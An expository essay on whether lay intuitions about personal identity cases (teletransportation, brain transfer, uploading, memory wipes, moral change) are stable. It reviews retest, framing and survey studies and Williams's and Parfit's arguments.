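# Instability of human intuitions about duplication, uploading and enhancement

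## The cases and what a divided answer can mean

Philosophers have long tested ideas about persons, and about what makes a life go well, by asking what people would say about imaginary cases. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, would she go with it? Would a copy of her mind in a computer be her? Should she enter a machine that supplied perfect experiences for the rest of her life? Psychologists and experimental philosophers now ask large samples of ordinary people such questions, and the answers are often divided. Some answers also change with the wording, the respondent's background, or which option the researchers describe as the status quo.

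A divided answer is hard to interpret. The respondents may disagree, but they may also have answered carelessly, understood the question differently, or had no judgment until they were asked. Philosophers who use a widely shared intuition as a premise need to know which of these happened, and so do developers who train AI systems on human judgments. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that such training usually collects people's moral preferences once and treats them as a fixed target. If the wording of the questions influenced the answers, a system that predicts those answers perfectly has learned the effects of the wording as well as people's preferences.

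### The five cases

In brain or body transfer, surgeons move the brain from one body to another, and the patient who wakes has the memories and character of the person whose brain it was. In some versions, a machine instead reads the memories and character from one brain and writes them onto another. Both versions separate a body from a mental history, which go together in ordinary life, and raise the question of which one the person follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, cites John Locke's answer that anyone conscious of a past life in some other body would be the person who lived that life.

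In fission, two people succeed one, with equal or similar claims to be that person. Parfit, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, credits David Wiggins with the first long discussion of the standard version, in which surgeons transplant the halves of a divided brain into two bodies and the two patients then live separate lives. The operation will probably remain impossible, but some real patients have disconnected brain hemispheres, and Parfit interprets psychological tests on them as evidence of two streams of consciousness in one person.

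In teletransportation, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars then builds an exact copy from new matter. The person who wakes there seems to remember pressing the button. Parfit reports that some people regard this as the fastest way of travelling, while others regard it as a terrible mistake because they think the traveller dies and a mere replica takes over. In a variant, the scanner leaves the original unharmed, so the traveller and the replica could talk to each other. In mind uploading, a computer replaces the new body and runs a digital emulation of the brain, either in the brain's place or alongside it. Unlike teletransportation, uploading also raises doubt about whether the emulation would have any experiences.

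The experience machine is a thought experiment about welfare, not survival. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that gives people any experiences they want while they float in a tank, with no memory of having entered. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his 1974 version offers two years at a time and his 1989 version offers the rest of one's life. Most people decline, including 84% of participants when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 version. Some of that reluctance may be status-quo bias, a preference for the current state of things simply because it is current.

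Enhancement has no single standard vignette. Respondents read about an intervention that raises a healthy person's capacities, such as a pill that sharpens a good student's memory, and say whether they would take it or whether others should. Enhancement differs from treatment, which restores capacities lost to illness. Unlike teletransportation, some enhancements already exist, so respondents bring their own experience and political views to the question.

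### One and the same, or exactly alike

Much confusion about the survival cases comes from the word "same". Two white billiard balls are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If someone paints one ball red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is numerically the same ball. Parfit notes that the everyday remark "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person" involves both ideas, because it means that one and the same woman now has a different character.

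The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* derives the strict rules of numerical identity from two principles: everything is identical with itself, and if X is identical with Y, whatever is true of X in itself is true of Y. Identity is therefore transitive, so if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z. Being exactly alike at two different times is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person at both. A woman of fifty hardly resembles the child she was, and a replica on Mars could match the traveller in every cell and still be somebody else.

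Theories of personal identity differ on what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another. One family of theories bases identity on the continuity of the body. Another bases it on psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and character. In ordinary life both imply the same answer, so philosophers turn to cases where their answers differ. Teletransportation preserves the whole psychological chain but none of the body. Fission is a problem for the psychological theory in particular, because each of the two resulting patients continues the original's chain, and if both were the original, the transitivity of identity would make them one person.

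A survey question such as "Is it the same person?" leaves unclear which kind of sameness the respondent should judge. A respondent may answer "no" about an accident victim to mean that she has changed, or "yes" about a replica to mean that it is a perfect likeness.

### How a vignette study works

A vignette is a short case, often a paragraph long, about which a study's participants answer questions. In the simplest experiment, researchers write two versions that differ in one respect and randomly assign each participant to one of them. Psychologists call this a between-participants design because each person reads only one version. For example, in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave online participants 15 moral vignettes and varied one adjective, asking whether the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy".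 Participants who see only one version cannot spot the change and adjust their answers to look consistent. The drawback is that no one answers both versions. In a within-participants design everyone does, but memory of the first version and the order of the versions can affect their answers.

The answer format also affects the result. A forced choice between "survives" and "dies" yields a percentage that is easy to report, but it makes participants with no opinion choose a side. A rating scale, say from 1 to 7, records strength of conviction, but a 4 may come from someone who is unsure, someone who thinks the traveller partly survives, or someone who thinks the question has no answer. An average of 4 may also conceal two groups, one at 1 and the other at 7. Whether participants judge cases singly or side by side can matter as well. *Moral Preference Reversals*, a set of six studies with 719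 participants, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but the ranking reversed when people judged the two together.

Researchers also try to find out whether participants have read and understood the case. An attention check is a question with an obvious right answer; of the 1,410 people who entered the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed all of them. A comprehension check asks about the facts of the story, for instance whether the machine might break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused the experience machine in Weijers's test rejected something the story had laid down, so they were answering about a different machine. Some, for example, worried about malfunctions even though the story said the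 machine works perfectly. But a researcher who discards answers too freely can throw out real objections. Weijers also set aside people who found the machine scary or unnatural, which the encyclopedia criticizes because artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

### Five explanations of an even split

Suppose that 1,000 people read a teletransportation vignette. Five hundred answer that the traveller survives and 500 that she dies. At least five different states of affairs could produce that result:

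1. People answer at random. They have no view, or do not care, and pick a button.
2. The wording settles it. People lean whichever way the description tilts them, and another description of the same events would have given 700 against 300.
3. There are two camps. Each participant has a settled view, and the views conflict.
4. The question is ambiguous. Half the participants judge whether the replica is one and the same individual as the traveller, half whether it is just like her, and they would agree if they were answering the same question.
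5. The concept gives no answer. Nothing in what people mean by "same person" covers the case, so whatever they answer goes beyond what they mean.

Some of these explanations can be true together, and a divided answer is likely to have more than one. A determinate judgment is an answer that a person would give consistently when retested, when asked in equivalent words, and when they understand the case more fully. Only in the two-camps explanation is every answer a determinate judgment about the question asked. If the question is ambiguous, people may still have determinate judgments that its wording hides.

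### Asking again

The easiest test is to ask the same 1,000 people the same question again some weeks later. If they form two fixed camps, all 1,000 will give the same answer as before. If each of them answers at random, about 500 will do so by chance. In both cases the totals will be about 500 to 500 each time, so researchers have to compare each person's two answers to tell the cases apart.

People with settled views also sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button. Suppose everyone has a fixed view but slips 10% of the time when reporting it. A participant gives the same answer twice if she reports her view accurately both times, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or slips both times, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected repeat rate is therefore 82%. For a slip rate of s, it is (1 − s)² + s².

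An observed 82% does not prove that this is what happened. A population of 640 people who never waver and 360 who toss coins gives the same figure, because 640 plus half of 360 is 820. A third session would not distinguish the two populations, since in both about 730 people in 1,000 would give the same answer all three times. After a fourth session, about 49 people in 1,000 would have split their answers two and two if everyone slips occasionally, against 135 in the mixed population. Separating a little noise in everyone from a lot of noise in some people takes at least four sessions, and few studies run that many.

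Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, in three to five sessions. They repeated six of the pairs twice in every session, shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were steadiest on the pairs where seven of the eight listed features favoured one patient. If everyone departed at the same rate, two answers to the same pair would match between 89% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Answers about teletransportation may not be as steady, because replicas on Mars are less familiar than kidney patients and answers in the study grew less stable as the choices grew harder.

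Psychologists routinely expect this kind of check, known as test-retest reliability, for survey instruments. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) argues that the procedures for eliciting moral preferences for AI assume a stability that moral psychologists have not found, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, describe stability over time as a relatively neglected issue in moral psychology generally. A participant who answers differently in the second week may have been tired, or may have thought about the question more. A high repeat rate rules out random answers but shows little else, because people can misunderstand a question the same way twice, be swayed by the same slanted wording twice, or remember what they clicked.

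### Changing the words

A framing effect is a change of answer caused by a difference in presentation that should not matter. Suppose 70% of participants answer "yes" under wording A and 50% of a comparable group answer "yes" under wording B. The experiment then shows that the wording affects at least 20% of people, and it may affect more.

To see why, sort everyone by what they would answer under each wording. Some would answer "yes" to both and some "no" to both. The others would switch, either from "yes" under A to "no" under B or the opposite way. Switchers in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Both of these populations of 1,000 produce exactly 70% and 50%:

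| | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | "Yes" only under A | "Yes" only under B | Total who depend on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest switchers | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Most switchers | 200 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 800 |

If pA and pB are the shares of people who answer "yes" to the two wordings, the share whose answer depends on the wording is at least |pA − pB|, here 20%. It is at most min(pA, 1 − pB) + min(1 − pA, pB), here 50% plus 30%, or 80%. A null result therefore proves little, because if both wordings produce 50% "yes", the share of people who depend on the wording could be anything from none to all.

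The upper limit assumes that each person has one fixed answer to each wording. If answers are partly random, it no longer holds. For example, if every participant had a 70% chance of answering "yes" under A and a 50% chance under B, the wording would affect all 1,000 of them. The lower limit still holds, because no one's chance can change by more than 100 percentage points.

Narrowing the range requires asking the same people both versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that earlier research on moral framing had not done this, and argue that between-participants designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects. They gave the same participants both versions of four kinds of framing.

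McDonald et al. (2021) estimated the size of framing effects on moral judgment by pooling 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average difference between groups was half a standard deviation, but it shrank to 0.22 standard deviations once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 would place the average person under one framing at about the 59th percentile of people under the other. An effect this small is still enough to turn a minority into a majority when opinion is evenly balanced.

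Expertise does not obviously make intuitions more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that, for the kinds of moral scenario they tested, neither framing effects nor order effects appeared smaller among people with high levels of academic expertise. Knobe once believed that washing one's hands or drinking something disgusting could shift moral intuitions. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (2020), however, he interprets a decade of experiments as showing that the tensions in people's intuitions persist across demographic groups and situations. These findings are compatible, because an intuition may stay the same in a dirty room and still change when the scenario is described with a different verb.

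### Two meanings, or none

If a split arises because the question is ambiguous, replacing it with precise questions should resolve the disagreement. Researchers can ask whether the person on Mars is one and the same individual as the traveller, and separately whether that person has the traveller's character and memories. If participants agree on each question, the original disagreement was about words, but if they still divide over the first, ambiguity explains at most part of it.

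Researchers can also use statistics to infer what people mean from the pattern of their answers across many items. Verheyen and Storms (2013) did this for everyday categories in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*. Some people think of sport as strenuous activity and rate hiking above darts, while others look for rules and rate darts higher, so they differ in their criterion. Two people who both look for exertion may still differ in their cut-off and disagree over whether hiking is strenuous enough. Identity cases should allow the same analysis. A participant who follows the body ought to reject survival by teletransportation and by uploading but accept it in total amnesia. One who follows the mind but sets a high bar would produce a different pattern.

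Individuals may not keep to one criterion, though. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students to classify 132 items in six categories and repeated the task a month later. The students changed 16% of their answers for established categories such as fish and tools, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. The model assigned 73% of the students to a different criterion in the second session for at least one category. An answer that changes on retest may therefore come from someone who has two meanings in mind and switched between them. A simple repeat rate would count that switch as noise.

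The hardest explanation to test is that the concept contains no answer. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term open texture for this in 1945. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead. The way speakers have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

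Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Speakers already apply vague words such as "heap" and "pink" inconsistently, and more accurate rules would help. For example, anyone can stipulate that "tall" starts at 1.835 metres. "Gold" has a firm use, but speakers could still meet a substance that passes every chemical test for gold while emitting a new sort of radiation. They cannot write rules in advance for gaps they have not thought of. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating semantic points from epistemic ones. The distinction matters here because a question may have an answer even if nobody can work it out.

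A gap in a word's meaning often opens when a background assumption fails. The word "mother" worked well while one woman supplied the egg, carried the child and usually raised it. Medicine then separated those roles, and there was no point in asking which woman was the real mother. "Same person" plausibly rests on similar assumptions: one body, one mental history and at most one successor. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers may repair such gaps by deciding the new cases one way or the other, letting the word take on two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". So if people in a future society all agreed that uploading preserves the person, their agreement might reflect a decision about how to use "same person" rather than a discovery about persons.

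Parfit reached a related conclusion about persons by imagining a series of operations in which surgeons replace some proportion of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. The proportion ranges from none to all, which is teletransportation. It is hard to believe that the patient survives the replacement of 49% of her cells but dies if the surgeons replace a few more. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases it is neither true nor false that the person who wakes is the patient. He also calls the question empty, meaning that one can know everything that happened without answering it. He compares it to the case of a club that stops meeting and a group that years later founds one with the same name and rules. Once we know this history, there is nothing more to find out about whether the group revived the old club or started another just like it.

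The claim that a question about identity has no answer is separate from the claim that it is empty. Parfit thinks "Is this the same person?" has an answer in nearly all actual cases, but even then the answer adds no further fact to the bodily and psychological ones. Both claims depend on his assumption that people have no souls or similar indivisible selves. If they did, every case could have a definite answer, even if nobody could discover it. Other philosophers argue on logical grounds that identity can never be indeterminate.

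Researchers could present the whole series of operations in a survey and retest the participants. If the concept doesn't settle the cases in the middle, answers should be steady at both ends and unsteady between them. Verheyen and colleagues saw something like this with everyday categories, where the only eight items to receive perfectly consistent answers were clear members, such as goldfish and hammer. But answers would also be unsteady in the middle if those cases were merely difficult, as the kidney study suggests. Researchers could also offer a third option, "there is no correct answer", and count how many people choose it. Parfit would expect few, because he thinks people naturally assume that the person who wakes must either be them or not. So even if the question has no answer, participants could still split into two large groups that hold their views confidently and never change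 them.

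## Whether a person survives losing mind or body

The best-known argument that intuitions about survival conflict comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described what seems to be one event in two ways and was drawn to opposite conclusions about who survives it.

### One event told twice

In the exchange story, A and B enter a machine that reads the information in each brain and writes it into the other. Afterwards the person with A's body has B's memories and character, and the person with B's body has A's. Before they go in, the experimenter says he will give $100,000 to one of the people who come out and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment.

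Suppose each asks for the money to go to the other's body, and the experimenter then tortures the person with B's body. That person remembers being A and making the choice, and complains that this is not what he asked for. The person with A's body is pleased, because he remembers being B and asking for this. It is natural to say that A and B have changed bodies and that A chose wisely but had bad luck. Williams concludes that in this story it seems rational to identify oneself with one's memories and character, whatever happens to one's body.

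In the torture story, a man who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning, then that you will have forgotten everything else, and then that you will have false memories copied from the brain of another living person. Williams thinks none of this should calm you. People can imagine waking from an accident in great pain with no idea who they are, and they would dread it. He thinks this dread reflects a principle that you could feel pain in the future whatever your psychological state is then, except in states such as unconsciousness in which nobody could feel it.

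But the torture story describes the same events as the exchange story, told from A's side. In the exchange story A goes with his mind into B's body, so B is the victim in A's body, whereas in the torture story A stays in his own body and suffers. Both can't be true, because the exchange produces two people and A cannot be numerically identical with both.

The tellings differ in that the torturer says "you" throughout and hardly mentions the other man. Williams doubts that either difference discredits the fear. To test whether the other man matters, he imagines six operations on A, each followed by torture:

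1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires invented memories.
4. The new character and memories happen to match B's.
5. The machine copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine does the same and also copies A's character and memories into B.

A plainly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and no later step seems to remove that reason. The same things happen to A's body and brain in the fifth case as in the sixth. Anyone who thinks A has left his body in the sixth case must therefore explain the fifth, where an exactly similar person wakes in A's body and nobody else has a better claim to be A. If that person is not A, A has ceased to exist, and it is hard to find the earlier step at which this happened.

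Parfit concluded from his own series of operations that the question has no answer in the middle cases. Williams considers that reply and thinks it would be no use to A. If A knows that one of five people will be hurt, he can hope it will be somebody else, because it will either be him or not. But if there is no fact about whether the victim will be A, he can't imagine the pain as his own or dismiss it as someone else's without answering the question that supposedly has no answer. Williams ends by hesitantly favouring the view that a person goes with their body, so a selfish A should choose to have the person with B's body tortured. Williams admits that this choice would be risky.

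Williams also noticed that he had told the exchange story in the third person and the torture story in the first. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, discusses Williams's claim that imagining a case from the inside supports bodily continuity while imagining it from the outside supports psychological continuity. If that explains the conflict, the conflict is a framing effect, since who survives should not depend on whether the story is told in the first or third person. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* suggests instead that a reader's prior commitment to a theory of identity can influence the response to the torture story. Philosophers have no special authority on how other readers respond, so psychologists began to ask those readers.

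### The first surveys

In an early study described in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024), Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) found that people judged that a person survived when psychological continuity held, but not when it failed. *How Many of Us are There?* (Tierney, Howard and colleagues) describes a related experiment by Rips and colleagues (2007), in which participants considered a case where surgeons put Jack's brain into a robot. They tended to think the result was still Jack only if the brain retained his memories.

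*Intuitions about personal identity* (Nichols and Bruno, 2010) replicated the finding of Blok, Newman and Rips. Participants rated their agreement that the person survived on a scale from 0 to 9. The average was 5.95 when psychological continuity held and 4.09 when it did not. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are close to the midpoint of 4.5. Most people could have agreed that the person survived even where the average was near 4. For example, if 60% of a group chose 6 and 40% chose 1, the average would be 4.0.

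Nichols and Bruno also adapted the torture story. Participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would give them painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain". The researchers then told both stories in the first person and both in the third, and the pattern stayed the same, which is evidence against explaining it by the difference in grammatical person.

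The sharpest conflict in these surveys is between what people say survival requires and what they expect in a particular case. When asked what a future person would need in order to be them, over 70% of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory. Over 80% rejected the statement that such a person "doesn't need to have any of your memories". Yet most people who read about the injections expected to feel them even with no memories. If over 80% of a population thinks some memories are necessary and over half expects to feel the pain without any, at least 30% must hold both views. This calculation assumes that the groups of participants were alike and that everyone took "be you" to mean numerical identity. In *Folk concepts of person and identity*, Berniūnas and Dranseika doubt that study designs like this one separate numerical from qualitative identity.

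Nichols and Bruno thought the general principle deserved more weight. Participants mostly still emphasized psychology even after reading a concrete case that suggested the opposite, and Nichols and Bruno took this as some support for the view that psychological characteristics are critical. Latham and colleagues are less convinced. When Nichols and Bruno asked directly whether psychology or the body mattered more for survival, the majority for psychology was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

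Nichols, Tierney and colleagues later proposed a different explanation, that people have at least two notions of personal identity, one based on psychological traits and another closer to the continuity of the organism. They told some participants that a person's core identity changes greatly around college graduation, and others that it barely changes. Among 182 people, those who read about great change thought they deserved less punishment for an exam they had cheated on a year earlier. Among 132 people, the same texts had no detectable effect on anxiety about a future root canal. The root canal result fits Williams's principle about pain, though reading a paragraph about graduates is a much weaker test of it than imagining the loss of every memory.

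### Eight versions of the story

Latham and colleagues added a case that Nichols and Bruno had not tested, in which someone's memories are wiped and the body does not continue either. They arranged the cases in a 2×2×2 design, varying the story, the outcome, and whether there were painful injections. Each participant read one of the eight versions.

In the transplant story, surgeons move your brain into an exact copy of your body and destroy the original. A scan then finds all your memories, values and beliefs intact in the successful version, and none of them in the failed version. In both versions of the memory-wipe story, doctors erase your memories and personality to prevent an infection, but your body continues only in the successful version. Some participants read versions that included painful injections. They were asked whether they would feel the pain, and the researchers counted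 "yes" as a judgment of survival. The other participants answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Do you survive the procedure?"

The researchers kept 733 of the 1,517 participants. In each of the eight versions, including those in which neither mind nor body continued, a statistically significant majority judged that they survived. With about 90 people per version, a majority must reach roughly 60% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

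In some versions, the answers still depended on whether the procedure succeeded. The chi-squared statistic below measures how far the answers after success and failure diverged; higher values are stronger evidence of a difference.

| Story | Question | Participants | Chi-squared | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Do you survive? | 165 | 19.1 | Fewer "yes" answers |
| Transplant | Will you feel the pain? | 163 | 1.5 | None detected |
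| Memory wipe | Do you survive? | 198 | 23.4 | Fewer "yes" answers |
| Memory wipe | Will you feel the pain? | 207 | 0.02 | None detected |

If the successful and failed groups were about equal in size, each of the two large values represents a gap of about 20 to 30 percentage points. So a sizeable minority cared whether the procedure worked, but only when the question was about survival.

Latham and colleagues suggest that the presence of pain counteracts the effect of failure, but their design can't establish this because every version with injections also asked a different question. To separate the effect of pain from the effect of the question, researchers would have to ask "Do you survive?" in a story with injections. The questions may draw on different concerns. Shoemaker and Tobia, in their review *Personal Identity*, argue that worry about future pain depends on physical continuity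 while responsibility depends on psychological continuity. People may also say they won't feel pain because they expect to be numb.

Even after a successful transplant, the answers to the two questions may have differed. The comparison gave a p-value of .007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time. Latham and colleagues reported no evidence of a difference because they used a stricter threshold to account for making many comparisons. The stricter threshold is reasonable, but the result leaves open whether the questions are interchangeable.

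### Three attempts to explain the majorities

Latham and colleagues tested three possible explanations for why most people judge that they survive when both mind and body are gone. They did this in a second round, keeping 1,109 of 2,311 participants, and compared the new answers with those from the first round. The comparisons are therefore between people recruited for different experiments.

Participants might assume that a bare stream of consciousness continues without memories or character. Some of Nichols and Bruno's participants had mentioned continuing "experiences" when explaining their answers about pain. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the failed versions stating that no stream of consciousness connected the mental states before the procedure with any afterwards. Most participants still judged that they survived, and the researchers detected no difference from the original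 versions. This is evidence against the proposal, but it isn't conclusive, because people commonly think they survive general anaesthesia and so may not take a broken stream to mean that anybody has died.

Participants may also have been deferring to experts. In the original stories, doctors described the procedure as the patient's only chance of survival, which implies that it can work. The researchers replaced the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the person survived. In every version, a majority again judged that the person survived, and the change of characters made no detectable difference.

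Participants might also lack a way to think of the person who wakes as someone new. Nichols and Bruno suggested that readers picture someone in pain, ask whose pain it is, and can think of no one but the original patient. Latham and colleagues gave the person after the operation a separate label, "Computer Name". They asked whether Computer Name woke up or would feel the pain, and then asked, "Are you Computer Name?" The label reduced the number of "yes" answers in the failed memory-wipe story but had no detectable effect in the failed transplant story.

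The question about waking or pain is a poor measure of survival here, because a participant who thinks that Computer Name is a new person can also answer "yes". "Are you Computer Name?" is a much closer test of numerical identity. Of 392 participants, 62.5% answered "yes" to it. The other 147 (37.5%) denied being the person who came out of the operation, in versions that the study counts as showing majority belief in survival. Answers to the two questions were positively but weakly correlated (about 0.18).

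### Whether people hold a minimal view of survival

Latham and colleagues conclude that most people are committed to neither a psychological nor a bodily theory of survival. People may believe in a featureless soul, which could continue without any of the person's memories, character or body, or they may have some other minimal notion of survival, on which either mind or body is sufficient but neither is necessary. Latham and colleagues also propose that people use three concepts: a minimal one of simply surviving, a psychological one tied to responsibility and prudence, and a bodily one for keeping track of people in daily life. More people would then judge that someone survives when more of the concepts apply, which would explain why failure lowered the number who did so in some cases.

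Nobody asked the participants about souls, and a "yes" to "Do you survive the procedure?" is weak evidence that they believe in them. In ordinary English, a patient survives an operation if she is alive afterwards. Someone is alive after the failed transplant, and the story calls the patient "you" throughout, so "yes" may mean only that nobody died during the operation. The failed transplant also preserves the brain as an organ, although it changes the brain's contents and destroys the rest of the body. A participant who thinks a person goes where her brain goes will therefore judge that she survives, without believing in a soul.

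The results also cannot show how much the use of "you" matters. *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity* (Omoge, 2023) discusses Nichols's view that imagination responds peculiarly to cases involving "I". Latham and colleagues told every story in the first person because Nichols and Bruno had found that doing so made no difference. But that finding came from the earlier cases, which did not include the failed memory wipe.

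The researchers excluded 52% of participants in each round, mostly for failing one of two multiple-choice questions about the story. They note that Nichols and Bruno saw failure rates of 33% and 44% among philosophy students on a single question. The exclusions make random answering an unlikely explanation of the majorities. Each question had four options, so someone answering at random would pass both about one time in 16. Even if everyone who failed was answering at random, random answerers would make up only about 6% of each final sample.

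The exclusions may also have biased comparisons between the two stories. Random assignment should have given the stories roughly equal numbers of readers, but the final samples contain 405 readers of the memory wipe and 328 of the transplant in the first round, and 625 and 484 in the second. The checks apparently removed more readers of the transplant story. In most versions, the researchers asked what the procedure "is expected to" do, so a participant who missed the sentence about the failure could pass that check and then reasonably judge that she survived. In the versions with scientists, the researchers asked what the procedure did, and most people still judged that they survived, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

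The claim that people are not inconsistent has a deeper problem. Latham and colleagues would have counted the pattern they attribute to Williams as evidence of incompatible judgments:

| Case | Mind continues | Body continues | Predicted judgment | Majority judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful transplant | Yes | No | Survives | Survives |
| Failed transplant | No | No | Does not survive | Survives |
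| Memory wipe, body continues | No | Yes | Survives | Survives |
| Memory wipe, body does not continue | No | No | Does not survive | Survives |

But the predicted answers would be consistent too. Anyone who thinks that keeping either the mind or the body is enough for survival would give those four answers. A "no" to the failed transplant doesn't show that the respondent considers the mind necessary, because the old body is gone as well.

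The view that a person survives if either his mind or his body continues fails only when the two continue in different people, as in Williams's exchange. A would then be both the person with his mind and the person with his body. Someone who believes in featureless souls can avoid this by holding that A's soul went to one of them, though neither memory nor appearance would show which. The surveys do not test this conflict, because no version in either round ends with one person who has A's mind and another who has A's body.

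Each participant read only one version, so the study also cannot show whether individuals are consistent. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both of Williams's stories and then tell them that both describe the same event.

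## What people mean by "the same person"

Over 80% of the participants in Nichols and Bruno's survey denied that a future person could be them without having any of their memories, but they may only have meant that losing every memory would change someone enormously. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues observe in *One—But Not the Same* that in conversation, context usually shows which kind of sameness a speaker means. When people say that a friend is not the same person after a semester abroad, they mean that the friend has changed rather than been replaced by someone else.

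Lithuanian has separate phrases for numerical identity (*tas pats*) and qualitative identity (*toks pats*). Berniūnas and Dranseika used them to test Nichols and Bruno's claim that people consider psychological continuity necessary for identity. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports that when the researchers made the distinction between the two kinds of identity explicit, Lithuanian participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

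In *Folk concepts of person and identity*, Berniūnas and Dranseika also distinguish being a person from being a particular individual. A patient named Jim might stop counting as a person, perhaps because he has no mental life left, and still be Jim. Like Nichols and Bruno, they assume that people's use of proper names reveals their judgments of identity, so anyone who still calls the patient "Jim" thinks he is Jim. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption.

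### Which losses matter most

In *The essential moral self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols tested which parts of the mind people treat as most important to identity. In their first experiment, 148 Americans read that surgeons had replaced damaged parts of Jim's brain with stock tissue. Jim woke either unchanged or missing one of four things: the ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires, or the ability to tell right from wrong. Each participant read one version and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. When he could not tell right from wrong it was 4.8, the only average on the "disagree" side of the midpoint, 4.

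In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change someone. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. Ratings for memories varied widely. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%, and losing traumatic memories 66%. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19%, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, although the deficits are similar in kind. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care most about the faculties that affect social relationships, above all the moral ones.

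The pill scale was a percentage, running from "They're the same person as before" to "They're completely different now". A percentage suits an amount of change better than it suits numerical identity, which on the usual view has no degrees. Strohminger and Nichols cite experiments in which people judged that a partly altered self partly survives, so some participants may think identity has degrees. But the scale can't distinguish them from participants who were rating how much someone had changed.

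People's judgments also depend on whether someone changes for the better or for the worse. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) adapted the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848 and behaved so differently afterwards that acquaintances called him "no longer Gage". Half of the 140 participants read that a kind Phineas became cruel, and half that a cruel Phineas became kind. They then rated whether they agreed with Art, who thinks that one person went through some changes, or with Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists and a different person has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

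Both averages favor Art's view, so the typical participant thought that Phineas was still the same person even after he turned cruel. Since the two changes are equally large, Tobia argues that cases like Gage's do not show that people think a big enough change ends a person. If the direction of a change doesn't affect identity, these intuitions are poor evidence about identity, and "no longer Gage" may be hyperbole, like "I'm not myself today".

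### Whether a change of character ends a person

Starmans and Bloom (2018) objected in *Nothing Personal* that many experiments of this type do not distinguish personal identity from similarity. A man who loses his conscience is unlike his former self, but he still owes the same debts and can use the same passport.

In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) replied that similarity cannot explain why the direction of a moral change affects identity judgments, because a kind man who turns cruel and a cruel man who turns kind have changed equally. In their experiments, participants' belief in a morally good essence accounted for their identity judgments, while their similarity ratings did not. De Freitas and colleagues infer that people think someone who loses his goodness is gone, and they regard passports and birthdays as matters of legal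 identity, which follows the body.

Starmans and Bloom's rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, accepts the effect of direction and even its explanation, that if people believe everyone is good deep down, becoming good will seem a smaller transformation than becoming evil. But they argue that Bob could lose his kindness and still exist, even if it was the most important thing about him. They also doubt that legal identity is so separate. If surgeons put Fred's brain into dead Bob's body, the law would give the patient a new name and legal identity, but nobody proposes doing this for a man who has become immoral.

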